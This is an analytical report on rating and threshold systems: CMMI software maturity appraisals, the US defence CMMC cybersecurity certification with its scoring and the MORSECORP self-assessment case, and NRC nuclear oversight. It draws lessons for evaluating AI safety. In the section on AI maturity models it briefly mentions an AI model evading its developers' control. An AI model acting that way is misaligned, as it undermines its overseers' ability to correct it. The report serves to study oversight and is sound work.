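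This finding about size matters because 72% of appraisals now cover units with 50 or fewer employees, according to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026). The Institute, which now runs the model and sells appraisals through licensed partners, presents the figure as proof that CMMI suits organisations of every size. El Emam and Birk studied a different standard and an older generation of companies, but their results give buyers a reason to ask small units in particular for evidence.

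Studies that compare several organisations have reached mixed conclusions. *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density* (Shah, Morisio and Torchiano, 2012) examined 61 projects and measured the number of defects delivered to customers relative to the size of the software. Projects developed under CMMI had only slightly different defect rates from the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Level 1 projects had significantly higher defect rates than level 3 projects, but five levels can form ten pairs, and comparing more pairs increases the likelihood of finding a significant difference by chance.

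Shah and colleagues also found that projects using a hybrid process had significantly fewer defects than those using the waterfall method, which completes one stage before starting the next. They concluded that process affects quality, but less than one might expect. Their results are consistent with a maturity scale that can distinguish disorganised companies from reasonably organised ones but has not been shown to distinguish good companies from excellent ones.

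A study of software for NASA missions had less favourable results. The contractor had records of more than 90 projects over 14 years, but detailed maturity data for only some of them. El Emam and Birk report that McGarry and colleagues (1998) compared maturity with performance in 15 projects. Maturity was not significantly correlated with defects, productivity, development time or the accuracy of effort estimates, although all the correlations were in the expected direction. With 15 projects, a correlation normally has to reach about 0.51 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

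### Maturity or the passage of time

The NASA records also show that the contractor's productivity and defect rates improved steadily throughout the 14 years, regardless of its work on CMM, and this is more damaging to the maturity model. Better tools, more experienced staff or greater familiarity with the type of software could have produced this trend. But development times and effort estimates for one class of systems did improve after the CMM work began.

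The same trend could explain part of Harter and colleagues' findings, because the firm's level mostly rose over the years. They checked team experience, staff turnover, team size and the number of releases, none of which made a significant difference, and the programming language stayed the same. But their model doesn't include the passage of time.

The firm's level fell from 3 to 2 in the thirteenth year and returned to 3 the next. If severe defects became more common that year and then less common again, a steady trend could not easily explain the change. Harter and colleagues report that lower levels generally went with a higher share of severe defects, but they don't test that year separately, and one temporary drop would be weak evidence anyway.

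The distinction matters to a buyer, who chooses between companies at one point in time. Suppose all companies improve at the same rate and also climb the maturity scale as they age. Each company would have fewer defects at higher levels, but a level 5 company might be no better than a level 2 company bidding for the same contract.

Comparisons between companies are also subject to selection bias. El Emam and Birk point out that companies whose efforts fail seldom publicise the results. Companies with poor processes also tend not to keep reliable records of defects or effort, so they can't show whether they have improved. Organisation-wide measurement is itself part of level 4. The available success stories therefore come disproportionately from mature companies.

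Contract records reduce this problem, because the Defense Department can require contractors to report cost and schedule whether the project goes well or badly. El Emam and Birk describe an analysis of past US Air Force contracts in which projects at higher maturity levels generally came closer to their planned cost and schedule. A later reanalysis reached the same conclusion. This is the most relevant evidence for a government buyer, but it doesn't measure whether the software was safe, and better-run companies may win easier contracts.

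Overall, the evidence supports using maturity levels to identify badly organised contractors, especially for large or complex projects. The evidence for level 5 is much weaker, because the strongest results come from one firm that reached it. Paulk and colleagues acknowledged in 1993 that less was known about levels 4 and 5 because few organisations had reached them.

### Level-mania

Once a higher level could help a company win contracts, the company had a reason to seek a better rating without changing how its staff worked. Paulk and colleagues described using the model both for assessments, in which a company looked for its own weaknesses in an open, collaborative setting, and for evaluations, in which government buyers used the findings to help choose contractors or set award fees. Staff had good reason to hide problems in an evaluation that they would admit in an assessment.

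Bill Curtis, who helped write the CMM, said in TechTarget's *CMMI* that aerospace companies had been strongly motivated to reach level 5 because they wanted defence contracts. He thought this had considerably improved the software in large defence systems. But he said that some appraisals he had seen were inaccurate, and that CMMI is "not a quality standard". Curtis had recently joined a company that analyses software, so he had a commercial interest in judging the product instead of the process.

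Osiecki, at the Defense Department, complained of "level-mania" in *Understanding and Leveraging a Supplier's CMMI Efforts* (2006). He warned that buyers had trouble telling the "practitioners in the marketing department" from those "on the shop floor". He said the desire for a rating too often defeated the purpose, which was to get companies to use better processes from the start of each project.

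The easiest way to inflate a rating was to choose what the appraisers saw. Paulk and colleagues had noted that a large company could define the "organisation" as a site, a division, a product line or any other unit, and that the choice of projects could also change the result. A company might then advertise one division's rating for work that another division would do. If only three of its ten divisions deserved level 3, it could have one of those three appraised and truthfully claim a level 3 rating. A buyer whose project went to a division at random would have a 70% chance of getting one below that level.

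In *CMMI*, a briefing for Defense Department engineers, Baldwin (2007) reported that developers worked at lower maturity levels than their organisations had "achieved and advertised". She also listed uneven training among appraisers and disagreement about what levels 4 and 5 meant. She gave no figures for how often suppliers fell short, so it is impossible to tell how much of the problem came from gaming the appraisals and how much from companies that honestly failed to spread good practices to new projects.

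The 2006 revision of CMMI, version 1.2, addressed several of these problems.

| Problem | Change in version 1.2 |
|---|---|
| Old ratings stayed in use | A rating expires after three years |
| Buyers didn't know which unit the appraisers had examined | A disclosure statement names the unit and projects, with their location, size and type of work |
| Companies could choose their best projects | Stricter rules for selecting projects |
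| Companies advertised ratings that buyers couldn't check | Companies that advertise a level or cite it in a bid must post the results publicly |
| Appraisers differed in quality | New qualifications and oral exams |
| New projects ignored the company's processes | New material on using them from the start |

In *Understanding and Leveraging a Supplier's CMMI Efforts*, a guide for buyers published by the Software Engineering Institute, Elm, Dutton and colleagues (2007) warned that high ratings alone do not guarantee a successful programme. In her summary of the guide's advice, Baldwin told buyers not to ask for maturity levels in requests for bids. She advised them to ask instead how well the supplier carries out the processes that matter for the project, and to check after awarding the contract that the supplier uses them.

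This advice removes much of the reward for a high rating, and checks during the project are harder to prepare for than a single appraisal. However, these checks cost more and happen after the buyer has chosen the supplier. The new disclosure rules were cheaper but depended on buyers reading the statements. None of the studies described here tests whether ratings became more accurate after the changes.

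Baldwin said that the Defense Department placed little emphasis on CMMI ratings. But the department later borrowed the idea of maturity levels for its cybersecurity certification of contractors.

### A five-level scale with two common answers

Companies still strongly prefer particular levels. According to the CMMI Institute, 75% of appraisals in 2025 were at level 3, 24% were at level 5, and only 1% were at levels 1, 2 and 4 combined. Among appraised organisations, the scale has therefore become almost a yes/no test of whether an organisation has reached level 5.

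If companies' process quality were normally distributed and correlated at 0.50 with later results, recording it only as "level 5" or "lower" would reduce the correlation to about 0.36, by MacCallum and colleagues' formula. That assumes the appraisers classified every company correctly. The disclosure statement may still contain useful detail, but a buyer who looks only at the level number learns little more than which of two popular targets the company chose.

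The CMMI Institute also reports that, between 2020 and 2025, appraised units listed 83,379 goals. They had achieved 88% of these and expected to achieve another 4% soon. Defect density, the most common target, fell by an average of 22%, although another passage in the same report gives about 28%. The average excludes the largest tenth of reported changes to limit the effect of extreme values.

These figures are much weaker evidence than their number suggests. The units chose their own goals and may have picked ones they expected to reach, as Anthropic partly does in its safety roadmap. They also reported their own results before and after, which certified appraisal teams then checked. The report has no comparison group of similar units without CMMI. It also doesn't compare the results of level 3 and level 5 units, so it can't show that a higher rating predicts a better outcome.

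### Maturity models for AI

In May 2026, the CMMI Institute announced that it would soon release an Artificial Intelligence Maturity (AIM) model. It adds AI material to all 31 areas of the current CMMI, and nearly half of the practices include something specific to AI. The institute hopes organisations will use it to compare and improve how they manage AI.

The institute's evidence for AIM was "remarkably positive" feedback from pilot projects and praise from a manager at Infosys, an IT services company. This may show that users find AIM helpful, but it isn't outcome data. The institute also has a commercial interest in AIM's success. Results from earlier CMMI appraisals can't substitute for such data, since they mostly concern schedules, costs and ordinary software defects, not whether an AI model helps someone build a weapon or evades its developers' control.

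The same gap matters for maturity models built on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST. A high score for documented risk management would show that a company has procedures for finding and reducing risks. To learn whether that score predicts safer AI, researchers would need to track later failures at rated companies, including those with low scores, which are the least likely to keep good records.

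Harter and colleagues found that, during development, maturity helped less when the requirements did not make clear what the software should do. Developers of advanced AI face an extreme form of this problem when they try to specify "safe" behaviour for situations they haven't anticipated. A maturity model might therefore predict routine failures, such as a missed security update, better than it predicts a new kind of dangerous behaviour.

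## US defence cybersecurity certification

The US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computers. Since 2016 it has required contractors that hold "controlled unclassified information", such as technical data about weapons, to meet 110 security requirements. In 2019 the department's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently meet these requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

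The department responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It had five levels, like the software model it descends from, and graded both a contractor's security practices and the maturity of its processes. A contractor could therefore have a control in place and still fail to reach a level because it hadn't documented how the control worked.

Contractors objected to the complexity, the number of requirements and the cost of outside assessments. In November 2021 the department announced a version with three levels and no maturity grade, which it finalised in October 2024. The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, said fewer levels would simplify the process for small and medium-sized businesses and that the new version matched existing federal standards. These reasons concern cost and convenience, and the department replaced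 the five-level version before anyone could check whether contractors with higher maturity had fewer breaches.

| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, if the information is defence-related, an outside firm, every three years |
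| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110 and 24 more | A government team, every three years |

The programme still has "maturity" in its name, but its levels no longer grade contractors. Officials choose the level for each contract based on how sensitive the data is, and the level determines which yes/no checklist applies. A company certified only at level 1 may have excellent security but never handle sensitive data.

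### How 105 points can pass or fail

At level 1, a contractor must meet all 15 requirements. Level 2 combines a score with must-pass items. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the current text of the regulation, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it doesn't meet.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | What a gap means |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Attackers could exploit the network significantly or take data |
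| 3 | 14 | The effect on security is specific and confined |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | The loss depends on how much the contractor has done |
| 1 | 51 | The effect is limited or indirect |
| No score | 1 | Without an up-to-date security plan, the assessor can't complete the assessment |

A contractor that has a plan but fails everything else gets the lowest possible score:

$$110 - (42 \times 5 + 14 \times 3 + 2 \times 5 + 51 \times 1) = -203$$

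The only two requirements with partial credit are encryption and multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A contractor loses three points instead of five if it uses multi-factor login only for remote users and administrators, or if it encrypts data with a product that the government hasn't validated.

A contractor with gaps can still get conditional status if it scores at least 88 points, 80% of the total, and its gaps are minor. According to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, the contractor may leave open only one-point items, plus encryption that is in use but not validated. It must still meet five of the one-point items, which cover outside connections, information on public systems, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access, and control of keys and other access devices.

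Four invented contractors show how this works.

| Score | What the contractor hasn't done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 109 | Escort visitors | Fails |
| 105 | Protect its systems when employees leave, a five-point item | Fails |
| 105 | Five one-point items that may stay open, such as limiting failed logins | Passes conditionally |
| 88 | 22 such items | Passes conditionally |

The two contractors with 105 points would rank equally on a plain total. The rule is right to separate them, because a former employee who can still log in is a more direct danger than a handful of minor gaps. This avoids the main flaw of an averaged score. It is less obvious that one unescorted visitor is worse than 22 minor gaps combined.

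The weights affect certification less than they appear to. A contractor must fully meet 63 of the requirements whatever its total score, so missing one of them prevents certification whether it deducts three points or five. The 88-point minimum affects only contractors that meet all 63 but lose more than 22 points on the other 47. For other contractors, the score mainly shows how much work remains.

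A contractor with conditional status must close every gap within 180 days or become ineligible for further level 2 contracts, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *DoD Issues Final Rule Establishing CMMC Program*. The contractor must therefore eventually meet every applicable requirement, and the score helps determine which ones it can meet late.

With so many requirements that must all be met, occasional assessor errors can fail many compliant contractors. If an assessor judges each requirement correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, a contractor that meets all 63 has only about a 53% chance of passing ($0.99^{63}$). The contractor can appeal, and the regulation allows some leeway. For example, assessors count a requirement with a temporary deficiency as met if the contractor has a suitable plan to fix it and is making progress. But this leeway also lets a lenient assessor pass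 a real gap. The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits assessment firms, lists "inconsistent conformity interpretations" among the problems it wants the department to reduce.

### Contractors that scored themselves

Contractors have assessed themselves on the same 110-point scale since November 2020, according to McDermott Will & Emery. The best-documented case of an inflated score is MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the Army and Air Force. It reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP didn't update the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

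To score −142, a company has to lose 252 points. Under the values above, it must have failed at least 56 of the 110 requirements, including at least 30 of the 42 most serious ones, which are worth five points each. A gap of that size can't be the result of a few generous answers on borderline items.

MORSECORP agreed to the $4.6 million payment in March 2025 to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. It admitted that it left its score of 104 in place for eleven months after learning of the lower one, but it did not admit knowing in January 2021 that 104 was wrong. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after a lower outside assessment. The case began with a lawsuit by a whistleblower, who received $851,000.

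Other contractors may have overstated their scores by similar amounts. GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* quotes a speaker as saying that government assessors told contractors with high scores that they were really "100, 150 points less". Since no requirement is worth more than five points, overstating a score by 100 means wrongly counting at least 20 requirements as met. This is one person's account, not a published audit, and government assessors may visit contractors they already doubt. The responsible agency had assessed 357 entities by October 2024, according to Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024). That is a tiny share of all contractors, but a random sample of that size would be enough to estimate the typical overstatement if the department published both the contractors' own scores and the government's.

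Some of the inflation is probably unintentional. Most requirements have several parts, and a contractor that fails one part fails the whole requirement. A contractor that has completed most of the parts may count the requirement as met, much as surgical teams ticked off checklists they had only partly completed.

Must-pass items make it more tempting for contractors to overstate their compliance. Wrongly counting a five-point item as met adds five points to a plain score, but under the level 2 rule it can turn a fail into a pass. The mixed design therefore depends more on an independent assessor than a plain score does.

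### Outside assessors and their price

CMMC was supposed to solve this by requiring outside assessments for most defence-related information at level 2. Contractors pay the firms that assess them, so the firms have a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness. As a safeguard, The Cyber AB accredits the firms and can hear appeals, and government assessors check each firm's own security before it can start assessing contractors.

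There were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. GAO criticised the department for not documenting how it would handle a shortage. If 20,000 contractors needed an assessment every three years, for example, each of the 92 firms would have to complete about 72 a year.

Cost has been the main objection since the programme began. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, later estimated that outside certification would cost a small firm up to about $593,800 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The two estimates probably cover different things, since preparing for an assessment can cost far more than the assessment itself.

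A cost of $593,800 spread over the three years between assessments is about $198,000 a year. A firm with a 10% profit margin would need almost $2 million a year in defence sales to cover that. Stone's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that industry executives warned the rule was pushing small suppliers out of military work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of more than $7 billion for the cost to small businesses as a whole.

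In 2024 the department argued that CMMC verified protections contractors were already required to have. On that view, much of the expense comes from the older requirements, and a contractor facing a huge compliance bill may have been promising security it didn't provide. The department offered small companies free training and security services, and senior officials could waive assessments for particular purchases. GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

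The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) sets out the department's plan to introduce the programme in four phases over three years. Phase I, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Phase II would have added outside assessments at level 2 a year later, but the department suspended it on 13 July 2026 and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. By then the department had come to agree with the contractors, and the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed CMMC for "prohibitive compliance costs" and for driving innovative companies out of defence work.

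During the suspension, officials may not require an outside assessment at level 2, or any level 3 certification, as a condition of a contract. They must also remove such requirements from open invitations to bid, according to Fox Rothschild's *CMMC Level 2 November Deadline Suspended Indefinitely* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* notes that they may still require level 1 or a self-assessed level 2.

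The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). This support is weak evidence about security, because many contractors would save money if the requirement disappeared. In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

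For now the department again relies mostly on contractors' own scores, and the government assesses a selected few. Matthew Travis, who heads The Cyber AB, argues that independent verification is indispensable. His organisation's role depends on it, but the MORSECORP case supports his argument. Assessment firms have asked the department how it will verify that contractors comply. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, conceded in September that this was "still something that we need to resolve".

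### Whether certification prevents breaches

Nobody has shown that CMMC reduces breaches. The department suspended outside assessments before they became a general requirement, and GAO's 2026 review examined its plans, training and supply of assessors rather than security outcomes.

Davies herself doubts that the present design is enough. She told a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment describes a company at one point in time while attacks keep changing. She also complained that the requirements protect data but do nothing to make a manufacturer's production line resilient. GAO noted that CMMC still uses the 2020 version of the 110 requirements, although the standards agency NIST issued a new version in May 2024. More levels or finer scores wouldn't fix any of these problems, because they concern what assessors check and how often they check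 it.

Contractors must report certain cyber incidents to the department, but comparing those reports with CMMC scores could mislead researchers. The requirements include logging and monitoring, so a contractor that meets them should detect a larger share of the attacks against it. Suppose one group of contractors suffers 10 breaches and detects 80% of them, while a less secure group of the same size suffers 20 and detects 30%. The more secure group would report eight breaches and the less secure group six.

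A fairer test would have government specialists try to break into both groups' networks in the same way. If the department restarts outside assessments, it could also draw lots to decide which contractors need one first, as the Norwegian hospitals did when they introduced the surgical checklist. Comparing contractors that have already paid for certification with the rest would be much less reliable, because companies that volunteer early are probably better run. Researchers would also need to track contractors that leave defence work, because if the cost drives out the least secure firms, the breach rate among the rest will fall even if none of them has improved its security.

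## Nuclear plant oversight in the United States

Reactor meltdowns, like AI catastrophes, are too rare for a regulator to judge safety by counting past cases. The worst accident in US nuclear power is still the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the plants, considers performance substantially worse once it adds 1 in 100,000 to a reactor's yearly risk of core damage, according to its *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024). If 100 reactors all got worse by that much, they would produce one extra case of core damage about every 1,000 years, on average.

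The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on proxies for plant safety, such as failures of safety equipment and sudden shutdowns. Until 2000, NRC managers used these proxies to grade each plant. Since then, the NRC has compared them with preset thresholds. The plants are largely the same ones as before the change.

### Grades from a board of managers

Before 1979, the NRC gave plants letter grades. *Reactor Oversight Process*, a history of the ratings by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the lowest grade, C, meant "acceptable" and that Three Mile Island had received B's. After the plant's 1979 accident, the NRC introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). Every 12 to 24 months, three NRC managers reviewed inspection reports and other evidence about a plant and graded it from 1 (best) to 3 in areas such as operations, maintenance and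 engineering. A 3 led to more inspections in that area, and plants that performed well waited longer for their next assessment (NRC, 1996).

The three scores did not divide plants evenly. In radiation protection, NRC staff later considered either a 2 or a 3 to be normally a sign of a poor programme, so an electricity buyer or local resident who took a 2 to mean "average" would have been misled.

About twice a year, senior managers also decided which plants belonged on a Watch List for closer attention. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) found that they had no precise criteria for this. A consulting firm identified ten unlisted plants whose performance data resembled those of listed plants. The NRC had known that about half of the listed plants were poor performers long before it listed them. Several current and former inspectors told GAO that they couldn't easily tell a safe plant from an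 unsafe one.

The Salem plant in New Jersey shows that the grades were not always slow to reflect problems. Its SALP grades began to fall in 1993 and reached their lowest level in the assessment the NRC sent to its owner in January 1995. The owner shut down both reactors that May and June. No rule specified how the NRC's senior managers should respond to such a warning. They had discussed Salem eight times since 1990 but put it on the Watch List only in January 1997, when they admitted that they should have listed it much earlier.

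Salem also had yes/no rules, and its staff got around one of them. In January 1995, they found that a valve would not open automatically as its licence conditions required. They had three days to fix it and, if they failed, another 12 hours to shut down the reactor. Instead, they decided that the valve counted as working because they could operate it by hand, and the reactor ran for another four months. The NRC later fined the owner $100,000 for its handling of this valve and a second one, which was less than half of the $249,000 to $310,000 that the NRC estimated a shutdown cost per day.

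### Preset thresholds and preset responses

The NRC's own staff had reached similar conclusions about SALP. In *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, Travers (1999) called the existing process "frequently subjective" and said its results were at times neither "scrutable nor predictable". The NRC replaced SALP with the Reactor Oversight Process in 2000.

Plant owners now report a set of performance indicators every quarter. Each indicator is green, white, yellow or red, from best to worst, depending on which preset thresholds it has crossed. NRC inspectors' findings get the same four colours according to how much they add to risk. The NRC then uses a table called the Action Matrix to place each reactor in one of five columns, which determines how the agency responds.

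A reactor with only green ratings goes in column 1 and gets only routine inspections. As its ratings get worse, it moves to a higher-numbered column. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) explains that reactors in columns 2 and 3 get extra scrutiny from the NRC's regional office, and that headquarters gets involved for those in columns 4 and 5. A reactor in column 5 has to shut down.

The matrix doesn't average the colours, so one white still counts even if sixteen other ratings are green. It also doesn't treat an accumulation of greens as a warning. In 1999, commenters on the design asked how it would deal with a plant that had many small problems, none of which crossed a threshold. The NRC promised to study whether it could measure the combined risk.

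The NRC also abolished the Watch List and stopped officially recognizing superior plants (Vietti-Cook, 1999, *Staff Requirements*). The agency gave up distinctions that didn't change what it had to do, as OpenAI did when it dropped its two lowest risk levels.

The new design has won some support from critics of the industry. In *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* (2014), Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, called it "less imperfect" than SALP, whose broad categories and long intervals between assessments made it easy to cherry-pick examples to support a preconceived view.

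### One indicator, from count to response

A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor. The NRC counts the unplanned ones over the previous four quarters and adjusts for how long the reactor was running:

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{unplanned scrams} \times 7{,}000}{\text{hours the reactor ran}}$$

The figure of 7,000 hours represents a year of operation at 80% of capacity. The NRC derived the thresholds in two different ways.

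| Colour | Scrams per 7,000 hours | What the lower limit of the band represents |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | No lower limit |
| White | More than 3, up to 6 | Worse than about 95% of plants in the 1990s data |
| Yellow | More than 6, up to 25 | An extra 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of core damage |
| Red | More than 25 | An extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of core damage |

Suppose a reactor runs for 8,000 hours in a year and has three unplanned scrams. Its value is 2.6, which is green. A fourth scram raises the value to 3.5, which is white. The reactor then leaves column 1 and the regional office begins extra oversight, regardless of what the NRC's managers think of the owner's promises to improve. Reaching red would take 29 scrams that year.

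The table's last two thresholds depend on models of how particular failures could combine to damage a reactor's core. AI developers have no comparable models of how a failed test leads to a catastrophe, so they can't yet set thresholds this way. Even for reactors, the thresholds match risk only roughly. The NRC applies the same scram thresholds to every plant, although the same number of scrams can mean quite different risks at different plants.

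Some of the NRC's thresholds have a weaker basis. The NRC expects plants to make at least 90% of key decisions correctly and on time in emergency drills. To set that figure, staff estimated the industry's success rate at 96% and took the square root of the average as the standard deviation, which gave 9.7 percentage points. They conceded that this may not be rigorous. For 120 independent decisions with a true success rate of 96%, the standard deviation would be only about 1.8 points. The 90% threshold may still be sensible, but it came more from a group of experts' judgement than from the calculation.

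Two of the most informative indicators, which count unplanned power changes and safety system failures, can never get worse than white. In the NRC's tests, these two matched its earlier judgements of plants most closely, and the NRC regards them as early signs of more serious trouble. But staff couldn't tie them directly to the risk of core damage, so they set no yellow or red threshold for either one.

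### How owners could manage the numbers

Some industry representatives argued that if the NRC counted manual scrams, operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. Gaming the count this way would make the plant more dangerous, which is worse than gaming that only makes the record less accurate. The NRC tried a replacement measure for six months but kept the original, because the replacement would probably have missed some scrams and fixing that would have made it more complicated.

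The drill indicator encourages a more useful response. If a plant gets 107 of 120 decisions right, it scores 89% and its indicator turns white. If it then holds two more drills with eight decisions each and gets them all right, its score rises to 90.4% and the indicator returns to green. NRC staff worried that adding drills to raise the score would make it less meaningful, but decided that they wanted the extra practice.

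They also saw that a plant could coach one team and use it for every drill, so they added a second indicator, which requires at least 80% of key emergency staff to take part in a drill or real event over two years. A drill counts toward participation only if its results also count toward the success rate. An AI developer that reports a success rate for its incident response could face the same participation requirement.

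Plant owners supply the data, so the indicators can reflect reporting habits as much as performance. GAO described two reactors with similar figures under the older indicators, one on the NRC's list of good performers and the other on its Watch List. An NRC official said the figures were similar because the good performer's managers reported more events than other plants would have. A simple ranking based on these figures would have penalised the managers for reporting more cautiously.

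### What the NRC tested the indicators against

Before adopting the indicators, NRC staff applied them to 17 reactors that the agency's senior managers had already classified as superior, average, declining or on the Watch List. The indicators could generally separate the poor plants from the superior ones, but were less good at identifying average ones. In a similar test, the indicator for radioactive releases turned white for none of the six good performers and only four of the 11 poor ones.

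These tests compare the new indicators with the opinions they were supposed to improve on, so, like the checklists in the catheter study, the indicators could at best match those opinions. The staff also set out to check whether the indicators worsened before accident precursors (events or equipment problems that bring a reactor measurably closer to core damage), but the NRC's summary doesn't report the result.

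In a later test, the NRC found that its indicator for scrams with complications detected every precursor involving a scram from 2003 to mid-2004 for which there was enough information. This shows only that the indicator detects serious scrams when they happen, not that it gives advance warning.

The best evidence of early warning comes from the older indicators, which in many cases had worsened significantly one to two years before a plant joined the Watch List. Part of that lead time comes from the NRC's delay, since it was often slow to list plants. Researchers could run a better test by comparing each reactor's colour ratings in one year with its accident precursors in the next, because precursors are much more common than meltdowns.

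### When almost everything is green

The NRC chose the green thresholds for scrams and several other indicators so that about 95% of plants would meet each one. One year's colour is not a reliable guide to a plant's underlying scram rate. If scrams happen at random, a reactor that averages one per 7,000 hours has about a 2% chance of having four or more in that time, which would turn it white. A reactor that averages three has about a 35% chance, so it would still be green about two-thirds of the time.

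The process did distinguish some plants in its first decade. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) counted 20 reactors that spent considerable time outside column 1 during that period, including seven that were outside it for at least half the decade. Preset responses had removed the NRC's discretion over when to list a plant, but they didn't guarantee that the plant would then improve.

Since then, the colours have become much less informative. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that the average yearly number of indicators worse than green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. All those in the later period involved sudden disturbances to a plant, such as scrams. This implies that the public indicators of leaks, radiation and emergency drills were green at every plant for ten years, so they could not show which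 plants were safer, as with Ontario's surgical checklist records.

Gaming could have contributed to the fall in threshold crossings, but a modest real improvement could explain it alone. The average number of scrams a year since 2020 is about half what it was in 2000–2004. If a reactor's average falls from one scram to half a scram per 7,000 hours, its chance of crossing the threshold into white falls by about 90%. The number of precursors also fell by about 60% over 25 years, which suggests that plants became safer.

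An advisory committee to the NRC warned in 1999 that the right threshold depends on whether the aim is to hold each plant to its own past level or to find plants that are unusually bad compared with the rest of the industry. Thresholds based on the industry's performance in the 1990s now do neither very well, since a plant could become twice as bad as it used to be, or twice as bad as its peers, and still be rated green.

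### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. The acid came from cooling water that had leaked through cracked nozzles in the lid. At the cavity's deepest point, only the lid's thin stainless-steel lining still held in the high-pressure water. The discovery surprised the NRC and the industry, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary from the Energy Department.

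The indicators could stay green while this happened because none of them measured it. The leak indicator counts only "identified" leakage, which is water that staff have traced to a known source. A dangerous leak through a crack could therefore leave the indicator unchanged until somebody found the crack.

*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that in 1993 the industry had concluded that severe corrosion of this kind was unlikely because staff would notice the leak first, and that the NRC had agreed. A task force the NRC set up after the discovery concluded that the damage had been preventable. It blamed the owner for neglecting safety problems, and both the owner and the NRC for failing to follow up on experience at other plants. It also found that the NRC, when assessing the plant, had failed to use information it already had.

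Going back to managers' grades would not obviously have helped. When NRC staff tested the new indicators, Davis-Besse was among the plants that senior managers had classified as average. The corrosion may have been much less advanced then, but the old system had not singled out the plant for special attention. More colours or finer scores would not have helped either.

In November 2002, the NRC's senior managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. At Davis-Besse, inspectors paid particular attention to safety culture, meaning whether the organisation puts safety first and its staff feel free to raise concerns. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the owner had fixed the organisational problems.

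The NRC stopped judging management in its inspections in the early 1990s, partly because it lacked the skills to do it well. GAO urged it in 1997 to start again. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) still identified safety culture as a significant weakness of the new oversight process, although the NRC was by then taking its first major step to address it. Safety culture is hard to reduce to a count with a threshold, so assessing it brings back some of the subjectivity that the NRC had tried to remove.

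The leak indicator did not change. The version in effect since January 2025 still counts only identified leakage, so inspectors and the plant's own staff must detect other leaks.

### The industry's private grades

After the Three Mile Island accident, plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which runs a graded system alongside the NRC's. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants to evaluate each site, and gives the plant a confidential overall grade from 1 (best) to 5.

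INPO wanted to keep its work separate from regulation. In 1986, it urged the NRC to rely on data the industry had developed rather than adopt its own indicators for formal regulatory use. Confidentiality may make staff more willing to admit problems, as the designers of the software maturity model expected of private assessments. INPO could also be blunt about management, a subject the NRC's routine inspections avoided. For example, it faulted Salem's managers over a 1994 shutdown that occurred after marsh grass clogged the plant's water intake.

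Because INPO's grades are confidential, outsiders can't check whether a poor grade predicts trouble. The public evidence consists mostly of industry averages. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, charts an INPO performance index and the share of reactors in the NRC's column 1. Such averages can't show whether INPO's grades improved safety, because NRC oversight, better equipment and growing experience affected the same plants. They also can't show whether INPO spots declining plants sooner than the NRC does.

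### Fewer inspections from 2026

The NRC's good results have become a reason to inspect less. In February 2026, King proposed cutting routine inspections at a typical plant by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Congress had told the NRC to look for efficiencies, and the president had ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The staff had planned to design better indicators first and then cut the inspections that those indicators made redundant. They gave up on a wholesale redesign after industry representatives said that the NRC already had access to the plant data it needed.

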